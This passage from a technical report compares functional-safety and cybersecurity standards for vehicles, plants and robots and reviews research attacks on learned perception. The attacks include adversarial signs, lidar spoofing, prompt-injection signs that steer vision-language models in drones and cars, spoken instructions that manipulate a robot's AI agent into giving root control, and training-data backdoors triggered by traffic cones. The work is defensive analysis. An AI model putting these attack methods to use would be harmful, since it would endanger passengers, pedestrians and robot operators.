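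In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. ISO/SAE 21434 also labels each provision as a requirement (RQ), recommendation (RC) or permission (PM), so RQ-05-14 is a requirement and the 14th provision of clause 5. Notes and examples are only explanatory. Part 2 of ISO 26262, on safety management, rules out reading them as requirements (ISO, 2018).

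A company can claim compliance with ISO 26262 without meeting a requirement if it shows the requirement does not apply to its project, or if it gives a reason for the deviation and has that reason evaluated. If the standard puts an ASIL in parentheses, the requirement is a recommendation at that level.

The standards are voluntary, so even their requirements bind only companies that have chosen or promised to comply. Contracts extend the obligation to suppliers. Under RQ-07-03 of ISO/SAE 21434, a carmaker that asks a supplier for a quotation must include a formal request to conform to the standard.

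### Communication between the teams in road vehicles

The 2018 revision of ISO 26262 added cybersecurity only as an interface to functional safety, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022). In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to the system-safety mailing list, Ward (2019) says the main requirement is for effective communication channels with related disciplines, with cybersecurity as the example. Ward, who works at the British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, notes that this requirement is among the rules on safety culture. An assessor can check that a channel exists, perhaps from the minutes of a monthly meeting, but its existence is weak evidence that an urgent warning would get through.

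Annex E of the same part describes possible contact points between the two disciplines during safety management, the concept phase, development and the period after production starts. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

The 2018 edition also introduced processes for resolving safety anomalies, which are conditions that deviate from expectations and can lead to harm. If someone alters the shuttle's pedestrian detector, that is a safety anomaly whichever team discovers it, so a company could send the security team's findings straight into these processes.

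ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching requirement on the security side, RQ-05-05. A company must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, maintain communication channels with them and coordinate the exchange of relevant information. Functional safety appears only in a note that lists such disciplines. An example suggests exchanging threat scenarios and hazards, cybersecurity goals and safety goals, and requirements that conflict. The shuttle's teams need much the same exchanges, but the standard leaves them optional.

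An older guide, SAE J3061, gave detailed examples of how the two processes interact. Ward wrote in 2019 that the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 did not yet include equivalent information. The finished standard, which replaced the guide in 2021, gives only the short example above for its requirement on communication channels.

The standards link the two teams more firmly in the risk assessment. ISO/SAE 21434 lists the concept-phase part of ISO 26262 as a normative reference, so some of that part's content counts as a requirement. Security engineers must use it to derive the safety impact rating of a damage scenario. The two teams therefore have to agree on how severe an injury is, even if they never discuss how an attack could cause it.

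RQ-07-07 requires the carmaker and supplier to notify each other if a requirement is unclear, not feasible or in conflict with one from another discipline. For example, if the supplier of the shuttle's brake finds that encrypting the brake's messages would make it react too late, the supplier must tell the carmaker. The carmaker must do the same if it notices the problem first. This duty applies between companies, so it does not ensure that the safety engineers inside either one hear about the problem.

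### Security work after the vehicle is on the road

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a series of steps from a piece of news to an incident response. Suppose, as before, that a tool for opening the shuttle's diagnostic socket appears online. Each step in the table is a requirement, and the last column shows how it might apply in this case.

| Clause | What the company must do | On the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
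| 8.3 Monitoring (RQ-08-01 to 08-03) | Choose sources, define triggers, then collect and sort information | The socket's model number is a trigger, so the news counts as a cybersecurity event |
| 8.4 Event evaluation (RQ-08-04) | Look for weaknesses in the product | The socket accepts commands from anyone with the tool |
| 8.5 Vulnerability analysis (RQ-08-05 and 08-06) | Decide whether an attacker could exploit the weakness, and give a reason if the answer is no | An attack path leads to both the detector and the radar unit |
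| 8.6 Vulnerability management (RQ-08-07 and 08-08) | Reduce the risk until it is no longer unreasonable, or apply an available fix | The manufacturer prepares new software and decides that it also needs an incident response |
| 13.3 Incident response (RQ-13-01 and 13-02) | Write a response plan and carry it out | Staff lock the sockets and check every shuttle for altered software |

The response plan in clause 13.3 of ISO/SAE 21434 must contain the remedial actions, the people responsible for them, a communication plan, a procedure for recording new information, a way to measure progress, and the criteria and actions for closing the response. A note lists suggested internal contacts for the communication plan, including public relations, legal, purchasing, quality management and product development, but not functional safety. A company can add functional safety, and the general duty to maintain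 communication channels is a reason to do so, but a plan without it could still satisfy the wording of the clause.

In one of the standard's examples of vulnerability analysis, engineers find that a weakness would be very hard to exploit and therefore do not treat it as a vulnerability. On the shuttle, engineers could dismiss the weakness in the socket for the same reason before any safety engineer hears of it, even though the socket undermines the assumption that the camera and radar fail independently. The company must write down its reason for dismissing the weakness but does not have to show that reason to the safety team.

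The standard is less strict about the means of investigation. A company must keep the configuration information it needs for repairs until security support ends (RQ-05-12), but the standard only recommends that it be able to recreate a suitable environment for the repair work, such as the original build tools and test systems (RC-05-15). Without that environment, engineers may know which version of the detector was in the shuttle but be unable to reproduce what it did.

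ISO/SAE 21434 is also limited to the vehicle's own electronics. It excludes outside systems such as back-end servers, although engineers can consider them in the analysis. One of the shuttle's two attack paths starts at such a server.

### The management system of UN Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is binding in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to handle cyber risk. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then needs type approval, official permission to sell a vehicle type. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not met the regulation's requirements for the vehicle.

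The management system has to cover development, production and the whole period until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The paragraphs that matter most during an incident are all requirements:

- **Paragraph 7.2.2.2:** processes to keep the risk assessment current, to monitor for attacks and respond to them, and to provide data for analysing them.
- **Paragraph 7.2.2.3:** processes to ensure that the manufacturer mitigates threats and vulnerabilities needing a response "within a reasonable timeframe".
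- **Paragraph 7.2.2.4:** continual monitoring that includes vehicles already registered and can detect attacks from vehicle data and logs.
- **Paragraph 7.2.2.5:** a demonstration of how the system manages dependencies on suppliers and service providers.
- **Paragraph 7.3.7:** measures for the vehicle type to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide forensic data.

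The regulation also requires reporting. Its threat annex lists attacks through back-end servers, which the risk assessment must consider. The regulation therefore covers the shuttle's update server, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

It has much less on functional safety. An annex lists "safe operation of vehicle affected" among the possible effects of an attack, and ISO 26262 appears only in a footnote, as one example of what the approval authority's own staff should know. Manufacturers therefore have a strong duty to respond to attacks but no explicit duty to involve the safety team. The risk assessment has to treat all relevant risks, so a manufacturer would struggle to do it well without safety engineers, but an authority can't point to a paragraph that requires their signature.

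*Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, a study by the German security institute Fraunhofer AISEC based on interviews with experts at six carmakers, suggests that coordination is patchy even within security work. Only four of the carmakers had any strategy for managing cyber risk across vehicle engineering, production and back-end services, and the divisions often applied it inconsistently. They rarely shared their assumptions or damage scenarios with one another. The sample is small, and the study did not look at safety teams specifically. But vehicle engineers best understand how an attack could injure someone, so it matters that they often don't share this knowledge.

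### Automated driving and ISO/TS 5083

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) comes closer to treating the two subjects as one. It applies to Levels 3 and 4, where the system does all the driving under defined conditions. A person must be ready to take over at Level 3 but not at Level 4. Clause 9, on vehicles in operation, covers cybersecurity monitoring related to the safety of these systems (9.2.3) and managing crashes and incidents (9.2.6).

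Both topics come under the heading "General", while the requirements and recommendations for all of clause 9 are in clause 9.3, which is about a page long. The topics are thus a recognised part of the safety work, but a manufacturer has to look in 9.3 for what it must do. The document is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published in April 2025. ISO has already marked it for revision.

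### IEC 61508 and its third edition

Outside the car industry, IEC 61508 addresses security through the hazard analysis. Clause 7.4.2.3 of edition 2 (2010) requires engineers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that such an action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, they should carry out a security threat analysis. Under clause 7.5.2.2, they should then analyse vulnerabilities to specify security requirements.

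For a chemical reactor with an emergency shut-off valve, the safety engineers must consider that someone might hold the valve open over the network. Working out how an intruder could do that, and what would prevent it, is recommended but not required.

Edition 3 keeps the emphasis on hazard analysis. According to IEC's scope statement for part 1, the series has normative requirements for malevolent action only in the hazard and risk analysis phase. The list of changes places security in clause 7.4.2.3. Notes refer readers to other documents for the rest: IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for security, and IEC TR 63069 for coordination between safety and security. The edition also clarifies its position on artificial intelligence.

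A 2025 IEC draft went slightly further. Its scope called it "essential" to take protective measures in all relevant phases of the safety lifecycle if a security assessment found a reasonably foreseeable risk. That sentence is missing from the scope statement in the November 2026 catalogue entry. It was not phrased as a requirement, but it made clear that safety engineers' work on attacks continues after the hazard analysis.

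Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026, and in mid-November the catalogue still listed the new edition as in development. It is already designated IEC 61508-1:2026, although The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Edition 2 remains current until the new edition is published.

### Guidance and requirements for plants and machinery

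IEC TR 63069, the document that edition 3 recommends for coordination, is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its three guiding principles are that security measures should protect safety functions from threats, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should be compatible.

The first principle also allows safety engineers to evaluate their functions on the assumption that the security measures are effective. This division of labour is sensible during design, because a safety engineer can't test every firewall, but during an incident those measures may have failed. If an intruder is inside the shutdown system's network, the calculated SIL no longer describes the system, and the safety engineers need to know that quickly.

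IEC TS 63074 (2023), a technical specification like ISO/TS 5083, applies the same approach to machinery. It identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for safety-related control systems, which keep a machine from injuring people. It would cover, for example, an intruder shrinking the zone in which a robot cell's laser scanner stops the robot when a person approaches, but not the theft of production figures.

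IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, is much stricter. Since the 2016 edition, clause 8.2.4 has required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, the sensors, controllers and valves that shut a plant down in an emergency. The assessment must describe:

- the devices it covers, including other equipment connected to the safety system
- the threats that could exploit vulnerabilities, and the possible consequences and likelihood of the resulting events
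- the phases it considers, from design to maintenance
- any further risk reduction that the plant needs, and the measures already taken

Clause 11.2.12 then requires a design with the necessary resilience against the risks found. The plant's safety engineers therefore need a finished security assessment, not just a note that an attack is possible, and in most companies that means working with the security team. However, a plant can meet the clause by rating the likelihood of an attack with a judgement such as "low" or "medium".

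Part 3-2 of the security standard IEC 62443 requires a plant to separate safety-related equipment from other equipment or, if it cannot, to treat the whole zone as safety-related. Part 3-3 prohibits security measures from interfering with essential functions, including safety functions, unless a risk assessment supports the interference. A password lockout that kept an operator from shutting down a reactor would be an example of such interference.

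### Should a safety standard contain security requirements?

Edition 3 has drawn sharp criticism from inside the standards community. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, warned the same mailing list that many people would be unhappy with how the draft treated cybersecurity, saying "it is essentially completely left out." Ladkin had worked on other parts of the draft but did less work with the maintenance teams from December 2019 because of how they handled cybersecurity. The quoted remark concerns the 2022 draft. The edition does retain a requirement in the hazard analysis, but the later scope statement confirms that it has little else on cybersecurity.

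Ladkin also called IEC TR 63069 "awful". A proposal was circulating at the time to turn it, with few changes to the text, into a technical specification, which could contain requirements. Edition 3 still cites it as a technical report.

Defenders of a narrow approach can argue that IEC 61508 is a basic safety publication, on which other standards build, and that detailed security rules in it would duplicate IEC 62443 and could contradict it. The rules would also go out of date, since attack methods change within months and edition 3 comes some 16 years after edition 2. Andrew Banks made a similar case for vehicles in the 2019 exchange that Ward joined, arguing that ISO 26262 was right to address the interaction between safety and security and to go no deeper.

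Martyn Thomas replied that this might be satisfactory for a safety standard, but that it left developers and assessors searching for an approved way to comply, and he knew of no international standard that offered one. Carmakers have had ISO/SAE 21434 since 2021, which answers part of the objection. Thomas also argued that most off-the-shelf components could not be used in a function that needs very strong evidence of safety, because nobody could provide equally strong evidence of their security. That problem remains. ISO/SAE 21434 has cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thorough the security work should be, but they are optional, and no rule links them to the ASIL. A company could therefore do security work of almost any depth on an ASIL D brake, as long as it can justify it.

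Safety and cybersecurity also overlap more than the defence assumes. Ladkin attributes 90% of listed vulnerabilities in industrial control systems essentially to a lack of strong data typing on inputs, meaning that a program accepts data of the wrong kind. IEC 61508 already recommends strongly typed programming languages for safety reasons. Better software engineering would therefore improve both safety and security, and a safety standard is a natural place to ask for it.

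IEC 61511 takes a middle course. It requires a security assessment with defined contents but leaves the method to security standards, so it duplicates very little. The same IEC subcommittee is responsible for IEC 61511 and IEC 61508. IEC 61511 has an easier task because it covers one kind of industry, but a requirement to assess the security of a safety function hardly depends on the industry. Referring readers to other documents is reasonable for firewalls and encryption, but the case is weaker for coordination between the teams, because the document cited for that is a technical report that contains no requirements.

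### Who may order a stop, and how soon must one team tell the other?

Suppose the security team finds signs on a Friday evening that someone has used the new tool on one shuttle. Forty other shuttles are carrying passengers. Someone has to decide whether to take them all out of service, and the security team may be the only people who know about the problem.

None of these documents specifies who decides how to respond to an incident. ISO/SAE 21434 requires the company to assign responsibility and authority for cybersecurity, and to name the people responsible for each remedial action. A note adds that those people "can have" decision authority. The company must determine whether the head of security may stop the fleet alone, whether a safety manager can object, and what happens if the shuttles belong to a transport operator that disagrees. UN Regulation No. 155 requires processes for responding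 to attacks but also lets the manufacturer choose who decides. In a plant, IEC 61511 requires a security assessment but does not give the security team the right to shut down a reactor.

The standards are equally vague about how quickly the two teams must contact each other. ISO 26262 can require a safety mechanism to react within a fraction of a second, but it sets no time limit for one department to contact another. The "reasonable timeframe" in UN Regulation No. 155 applies to mitigating the threat. A manufacturer could meet it by releasing a software update after three weeks, even if it told its safety engineers only on the last day. Fraunhofer AISEC similarly concluded that security standards call for communication channels and aligned criteria but do not prescribe in detail how divisions should work together day to day.

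A company can fill the gap through the rules and processes that RQ-05-02 already requires for its cybersecurity work. For example, one rule could require the security team to call the safety engineer on duty within an hour of any suspected change to a part with an ASIL, and allow either of them to stop the fleet.

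## What have attacks on learned perception and robot control shown?

Requiring the security team to report any suspected change to a safety-related part helps only when an attack changes a part. Researchers have hidden pedestrians from a car's sensors and misdirected drones in simulation without altering anything inside the machine. They have also taken full control of humanoid robots through ordinary hacking, without fooling a learned component.

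### Three routes to a dangerous action

The table applies the routes to the driverless shuttle.

| Route | What the attacker does | What stays intact | Sign of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the software around the model | Takes over the driving computer and sends motor or brake commands | The model, which the attacker can bypass | Unexpected logins, commands or changed files |
| Misleading an intact model | Places a printed pattern, false laser echoes or a deceptive sign in front of the sensors | All hardware and software | None inside the vehicle |
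| Corrupting the training data or model file | Slips bad examples into the training set, or replaces the finished file | The program that runs the model | None if the bad data enter before release |

Only a break-in to the surrounding software looks like a conventional intrusion. Someone gains unauthorized access, as in the Jeep hack that led to a recall in 2015, and security teams can search logs, network traffic and files for traces.

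An attacker can mislead an intact model by arranging a scene that the camera then records accurately. This requires no login, and every signature check still passes. Bad training data can be just as hard to notice, because the manufacturer itself trains, tests and signs the corrupted model, so the file on the vehicle matches the approved one. By contrast, an attacker who wants to replace the file after release must first break into the vehicle or the update server.

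### Traffic signs on commercial cars

Much of the research on misleading inputs uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model get them wrong. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) presented the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving conditions, but it remained unclear whether they would also fool other cars' systems.

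Published attacks on traffic sign recognition mostly fail against commercial cars, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The researchers tried the attacks on four cars, in 30 combinations. Two succeeded, both on the same car and both against STOP signs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that first proposed the attacks.

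The main explanation is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must prevent recognition in every camera frame until the car has passed it. Suppose an attack works in 95% of frames and the car takes 20 frames of the sign. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Making a false sign appear is easier because one success may be enough. Over the same 20 frames, an attack that works in 10% of frames would have a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real frames are not independent, since a pattern that works in one usually works in the next, so the true gap between hiding a sign and making one appear is smaller.

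The cars in these tests drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park, with three runs for each combination. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away has it in view for about 13 seconds at that speed but only about 2 seconds at 30 mph, so hiding a sign could be easier on a real road than these results suggest.

### Lidar at road speed

Lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses, and an attacker can overwrite the returning pulses with stronger ones. Earlier tests of this attack used stationary or very slow targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the same symposium, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests from the side of a private road against a car up to 110 metres away. They measured whether a neural network still detected a pedestrian in the lidar data, then ran separate tests on a self-driving vehicle.

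| Test | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 60 km/h with a Livox Horizon lidar, pedestrian 20 to 30 m away | Detected 100% of the time | Missed 96% of the time |
| Car at 60 km/h with a Hesai AT128 lidar, pedestrian 40 to 50 m away | Detected 70% of the time | Missed 100% of the time |
| The same car and lidar, pedestrian 20 to 30 m away | Detected 49% of the time | Missed 50% of the time |
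| Self-driving vehicle at up to 5 km/h, inflatable mock car ahead | Stopped 7 m short | Drove into it |
| Self-driving vehicle at up to 15 km/h, clear road | Kept driving | Stopped in front of a wall that did not exist |

The Livox result is the most serious for safety. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting its reaction time, so a pedestrian who becomes visible only at that distance is too close for the car to stop in time. The AT128 is harder to spoof because it checks whether returning pulses are its own, a feature that manufacturers added to stop lidars from interfering with each other. At 20 to 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% in the table does not show that the attack worked at that range.

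No test combined high speed with a self-driving vehicle. The vehicle that hit the mock car was a research platform with one lidar and open-source driving software. It found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network, so the crash shows that false sensor data can defeat a driving system even if it has no learned component. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that vehicles such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar.

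Lidar also helps a vehicle work out where it is. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated the first real-world spoofing attack on a lidar-equipped robot's positioning during a long drive. The margin between a car and its lane markings is typically less than a metre, so a small positioning error can take the car into the next lane even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

### Why complete vehicles resist some attacks and not others

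A detector's output passes through several more stages before it affects the vehicle's motion. Tracking software follows each object and can keep track of it through a few missed frames, and the planner may already be slowing the vehicle for another reason. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that made the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the complete driving system.

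A driver or a separate safety function can also intervene. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) evaluated attacks on the neural network in a production adaptive cruise control system, taking human drivers and emergency braking into account. Both helped to prevent harm. The shuttle has no driver, so it depends entirely on its radar brake for that protection.

Additional sensors help only if the attacker cannot deceive them together and the software combines their data sensibly. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Forty-one manipulated the raw sensor input, and only six attacked the stage that combines data from several sensors. Many of the studies recommend combining sensors as a defence but give no evidence that it would stop the attack they studied. Khan and colleagues simulated a joint attack on camera and lidar that produced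 convincing phantom objects. On the shuttle, an attacker would need to deceive only the camera, because the camera can cancel a radar stop.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* also describes a study in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker is another vehicle that stays near the victim and keeps influencing its decisions, gradually leading it off its route. Tracking over many frames offers less protection against an attacker who is present in all of them. The only physical test of this attack used a small model car.

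Some newer designs use an end-to-end planner, a model that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car, so they have no separate detector whose errors a later stage could correct. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patterns against three such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. In one driving log, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25% for the third. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so the log may contain only a dozen scenes. The results across all logs are stronger evidence, though still not from tests on a real car. The share of scenes in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

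Most of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed used recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. The success rates are useful for comparing models, but they come mostly from outside physical testing, so an engineer cannot use them in a hazard analysis as the chance that an attack will cause a crash.

### Machines that follow written or spoken instructions

Some drones and robots use a large vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs a decision, such as whether to land. These models process text that appears in images, so an attacker can give them instructions on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised both the wording and the appearance of such signs. In simulation, their attacks succeeded up to 95.5% of the time against a drone that tracks objects, 81.8% against a driving model and 72.8% against a drone making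 an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate reached at least 87%.

Not every sign with a command worked. In one example, the driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but drove on when the sign showed the same word in different colours. A test with one plain sign could therefore make a model look safer than it is. The attacker needs no physical contact with the machine or access to its software, and can remove the sign afterwards.

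Unlike the models Burbano and colleagues tested, vision-language-action models use a single network to turn images and instructions into movement, without a written decision in between. The CHAI attack targets that written decision, so its success rates do not directly apply to these models. Without a written decision to check before the machine moves, a runtime monitor would have to check the movement itself.

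Speech can work in the same way as a sign. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* ("A hack? No, we just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person"), reported a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Researchers gave spoken instructions to a Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and called the technique "kinetic prompt injection".

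Such an input can also lead to a conventional break-in. Qu, Xu and Xiao described in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC, how they used crafted instructions to manipulate the AI agent in Unitree robots and gain full control of the robot's computer. An incident that starts as a misleading input may therefore need the same response as an intrusion, including a check for altered software.

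### Corrupted training data and model files

Poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. A poisoned model can contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. Khan and colleagues describe such an attack on lane detection, in which the trigger was a set of traffic cones. When the trigger is absent, the model can behave normally and pass its tests. The backdoor is present in every vehicle that uses the model.

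Poisoning has received little attention in research on vehicle perception. Only seven of the 48 studies attacked the processing stage, and that group includes other methods besides poisoning.

An attack that alters a finished file works only if the machine fails to recognise the unauthorised change. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robot would still trust them. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree robot model on sale in February 2026. The entry concerns firmware in general and does not show that anyone replaced a learned component, but a learned model delivered in such an update would be no better protected than the rest of it.

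### Full control of Unitree robots

Flaws in Unitree's robots let an attacker take control without attacking the AI model. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records a weakness in the Bluetooth setup process of the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run commands as "root", the account with unrestricted control of a computer. Researchers disclosed the attack in September 2025 under the name UniPwn and showed that it could spread from one robot to another. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* summarises a separate analysis of the G1 by the security firm Alias Robotics, which found that all units share one encryption key, so anyone who extracts it from one robot has it for all of them.

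Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and Andreas Makris, two researchers quoted in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, wanted Unitree to respond much better to users and security researchers. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth as a temporary measure, but said that securing the robot "for real" requires hacking it.

In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described further flaws in the Go2 that gave attackers two ways to take full control of it. An ordinary key press on the robot's handheld controller could then trigger the attacker's code. An investigator who saw only the controller's commands might conclude that the operator had made a mistake.

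On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, about the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two attacks, one over a local network and one that starts over Bluetooth. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the Bluetooth attack needed no pairing or password and gave control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. A hacked G1 could pass the attack on to another G1 in range, though Laflamme tested this only on two robots in one room. Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) notes that both attacks require the attacker to be nearby.

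Unitree closed part of the Bluetooth route before publication. Its cloud service had given a robot's secret key to any logged-in user until July, when the company began checking that the user owned the robot. When Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not find a confirmed firmware fix for either flaw. Laflamme later said that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not tested it. Laflamme also praised the company's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards. This account of Unitree's response comes from Laflamme.

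For functional safety, root access to the movement computer matters more than the individual flaws, because an attacker who has it also controls any speed limit or collision stop that runs as software on that computer. To stay out of the attacker's control, a safety function would have to run on separate hardware that the movement computer cannot reprogram. An attack that spreads between robots also undermines any assumption that the machines in a fleet fail independently.

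The Vision 60, a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, has similar problems to Unitree's robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three flaws in its controller app. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another let an attacker disconnect the real operator and prevent them from taking back control. No fix had been reported when INCIBE, the Spanish cyber security agency, published its advisory.

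### Learned controllers in industrial plants

The tests above involved vehicles, drones and mobile robots, so their success rates are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could mislead a model that controls a furnace or a reactor. Such a model usually receives temperatures and pressures through the plant's wiring and network, and an attacker would normally need to break into these by conventional means before feeding it false values. Cameras are an exception, because someone standing beside a conveyor or a robot cell could mislead a model that detects people there, much as an attacker could on a road.

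A plant may also have a separate shutdown system with its own sensors and no learned component. If false readings make a model overheat a reactor, that system can still cut the heat, unless the attacker has also compromised it. The Triton malware of 2017 targeted such a system.

### Demonstrations, disclosed vulnerabilities and attacks in the field

In the sign and lidar demonstrations, researchers chose the place, the target and the moment, and showed that an attack can work under those conditions. A vulnerability record shows instead that a product on the market has a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it. For example, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) gives a critical flaw in the Go2 a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and lists it as "Not known to be exploited".

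On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 255 of the records concern robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these weaknesses over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but this figure is not a count of attacks.

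Attacks in the field are the hardest to document. If an attacker holds up a deceptive sign and removes it after the crash, the vehicle's software will be unaltered and its records may look just like those of an ordinary model error. None of the studies and vulnerability records described here reports an injury from an attack on a learned controller, but they would be unlikely to, because they document weaknesses rather than accidents. The tram attack in Lodz did cause injuries, but it involved no learned component.

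## Where do the standards leave learned components uncovered?

A printed pattern can hide a pedestrian from the shuttle's camera without any part of the shuttle malfunctioning. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it does not cover this case. Security engineers can rate the pattern as an attack under ISO/SAE 21434, but that standard does not specify how well a neural network must resist one. Standards bodies have begun to write documents for learned components, but so far these cover errors in much more detail than attacks, and some are still drafts.

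### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a guide to AI in safety functions, is a technical report and contains no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

The report classifies each use of AI in two ways. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function:

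| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | The detector determines whether the shuttle brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A model reports that the camera lens is getting dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the rule for when the radar unit brakes |
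| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A speed planner makes emergency stops more or less frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A chatbot answers passengers' questions on its own computer |

The detector belongs at level A1 because the camera can cancel a radar stop, which makes the detector part of the safety function on this shuttle. The manufacturer might argue for level C on the grounds that the radar brake alone is the safety function and the detector only does the ordinary driving.

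The technology class describes how far existing functional safety standards apply to the AI. In class I they apply fully, as with a simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. In class II they cover only part of the task, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III they do not apply, and no other methods are known to reduce the risk enough.

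| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus requirements worked out for the case | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

One component can contain parts from different classes. The program libraries that run the detector's calculations can be class I, because engineers can review them like any other software. The trained network is more likely to be class II or III. The report has no test for deciding between the two, so two assessors could classify the shuttle's network differently. For levels A1 to C, the report also assumes that all training happens during development. A detector that kept learning on the road would fit only at level D.

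### Why class III has no accepted route

In conventional safety engineering, the hazard analysis identifies a risk, engineers specify a measure against it, programmers implement the measure, and testers check it separately. TR 5469 lists several reasons why this does not work for a learned component. Training data replace the specification, so there are no individual statements to test. Measures against different hazards also affect one another. For example, if developers add night-time pictures of people pushing bicycles, a detector may become worse at recognising children in daylight.

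Test coverage is another problem. The branches of a conventional program correspond to some degree to the cases it has to handle, so a tester who runs every branch learns something about every case. The parts of a neural network do not correspond to situations on the road in this way.

The report describes two ways round these problems. Engineers can analyse the trained model until people understand what it will do. If they succeeded completely, they could treat the model as class I, but this is generally the harder way. Or they can judge the model indirectly, from how developers built and tested it. For that, the data have to meet four criteria, which for one of the shuttle's hazards might look like this:

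1. The data include the scenario from the HARA, a person crossing at night with a bicycle.
2. The test data cover all reasonable variations, such as rain, a dark coat or a cargo bicycle.
3. There are enough different examples of each variation.
4. The detector's results stay stable across pictures that a human would put in the same group.

If the developers can show this for every hazard, they can argue for class II. A robot that obeys any spoken instruction is more likely to fall into class III, because nobody can list the situations its data should cover.

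Test driving cannot replace this argument. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of driving t hours without one is e^(−rt). For 95% confidence that r is below 10⁻⁷, the upper limit for SIL 3, the fleet must drive about 3/10⁻⁷, or 30 million, hours without a dangerous failure. The 41 shuttles in the earlier example would need more than 83 years of driving day and night, and would have to start again with each new version of the detector. The result would also hold only for conditions like those encountered during the test, and an attacker can create different ones.

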